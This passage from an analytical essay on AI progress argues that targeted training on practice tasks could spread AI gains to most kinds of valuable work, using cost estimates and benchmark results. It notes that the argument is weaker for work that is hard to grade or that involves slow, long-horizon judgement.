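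Models show a similar weakness on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's more open-ended tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Models lag on such work, but Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

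Even if recent gains come mostly from targeted training, one can still expect AI to do most valuable work before long, because developers can keep adding tasks to their training until few important ones remain outside it. An expensive practice task costs $2,000, so 1,000 tasks for each of 1,000 kinds of work would cost $2 billion. Even ten times that amount is similar to what OpenAI was expected to spend in a year on computing for research and development. The cost of writing practice tasks alone is therefore unlikely to stop developers from taking this approach.

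Catching up need not take long either. After three years in the mostly targeted world, a task the developer hasn't trained for is 24 points behind the tested ones. If the developer then trains for it with existing methods, and its score rises 30 points a year while scores on the tested tasks still rise 10, the gap closes in a little over a year. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to above 97% within eight months, so gains that fast are possible on at least some new kinds of task.

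This reply is persuasive for work that many people do, that changes slowly and that is easy to grade. It is weaker for choosing a research direction or running an organisation, where a good decision may take years to recognise and there are few comparable cases to practise on. If models cannot yet design useful evaluations, training them on new kinds of work also still depends on people, because designing practice tasks takes much the same care. Under this account, the benchmark trend is not enough to predict when a particular job will be automated. The forecaster also has to estimate when a developer will start training for it, which could be a long time away if the job has few workers or its results are hard to measure.
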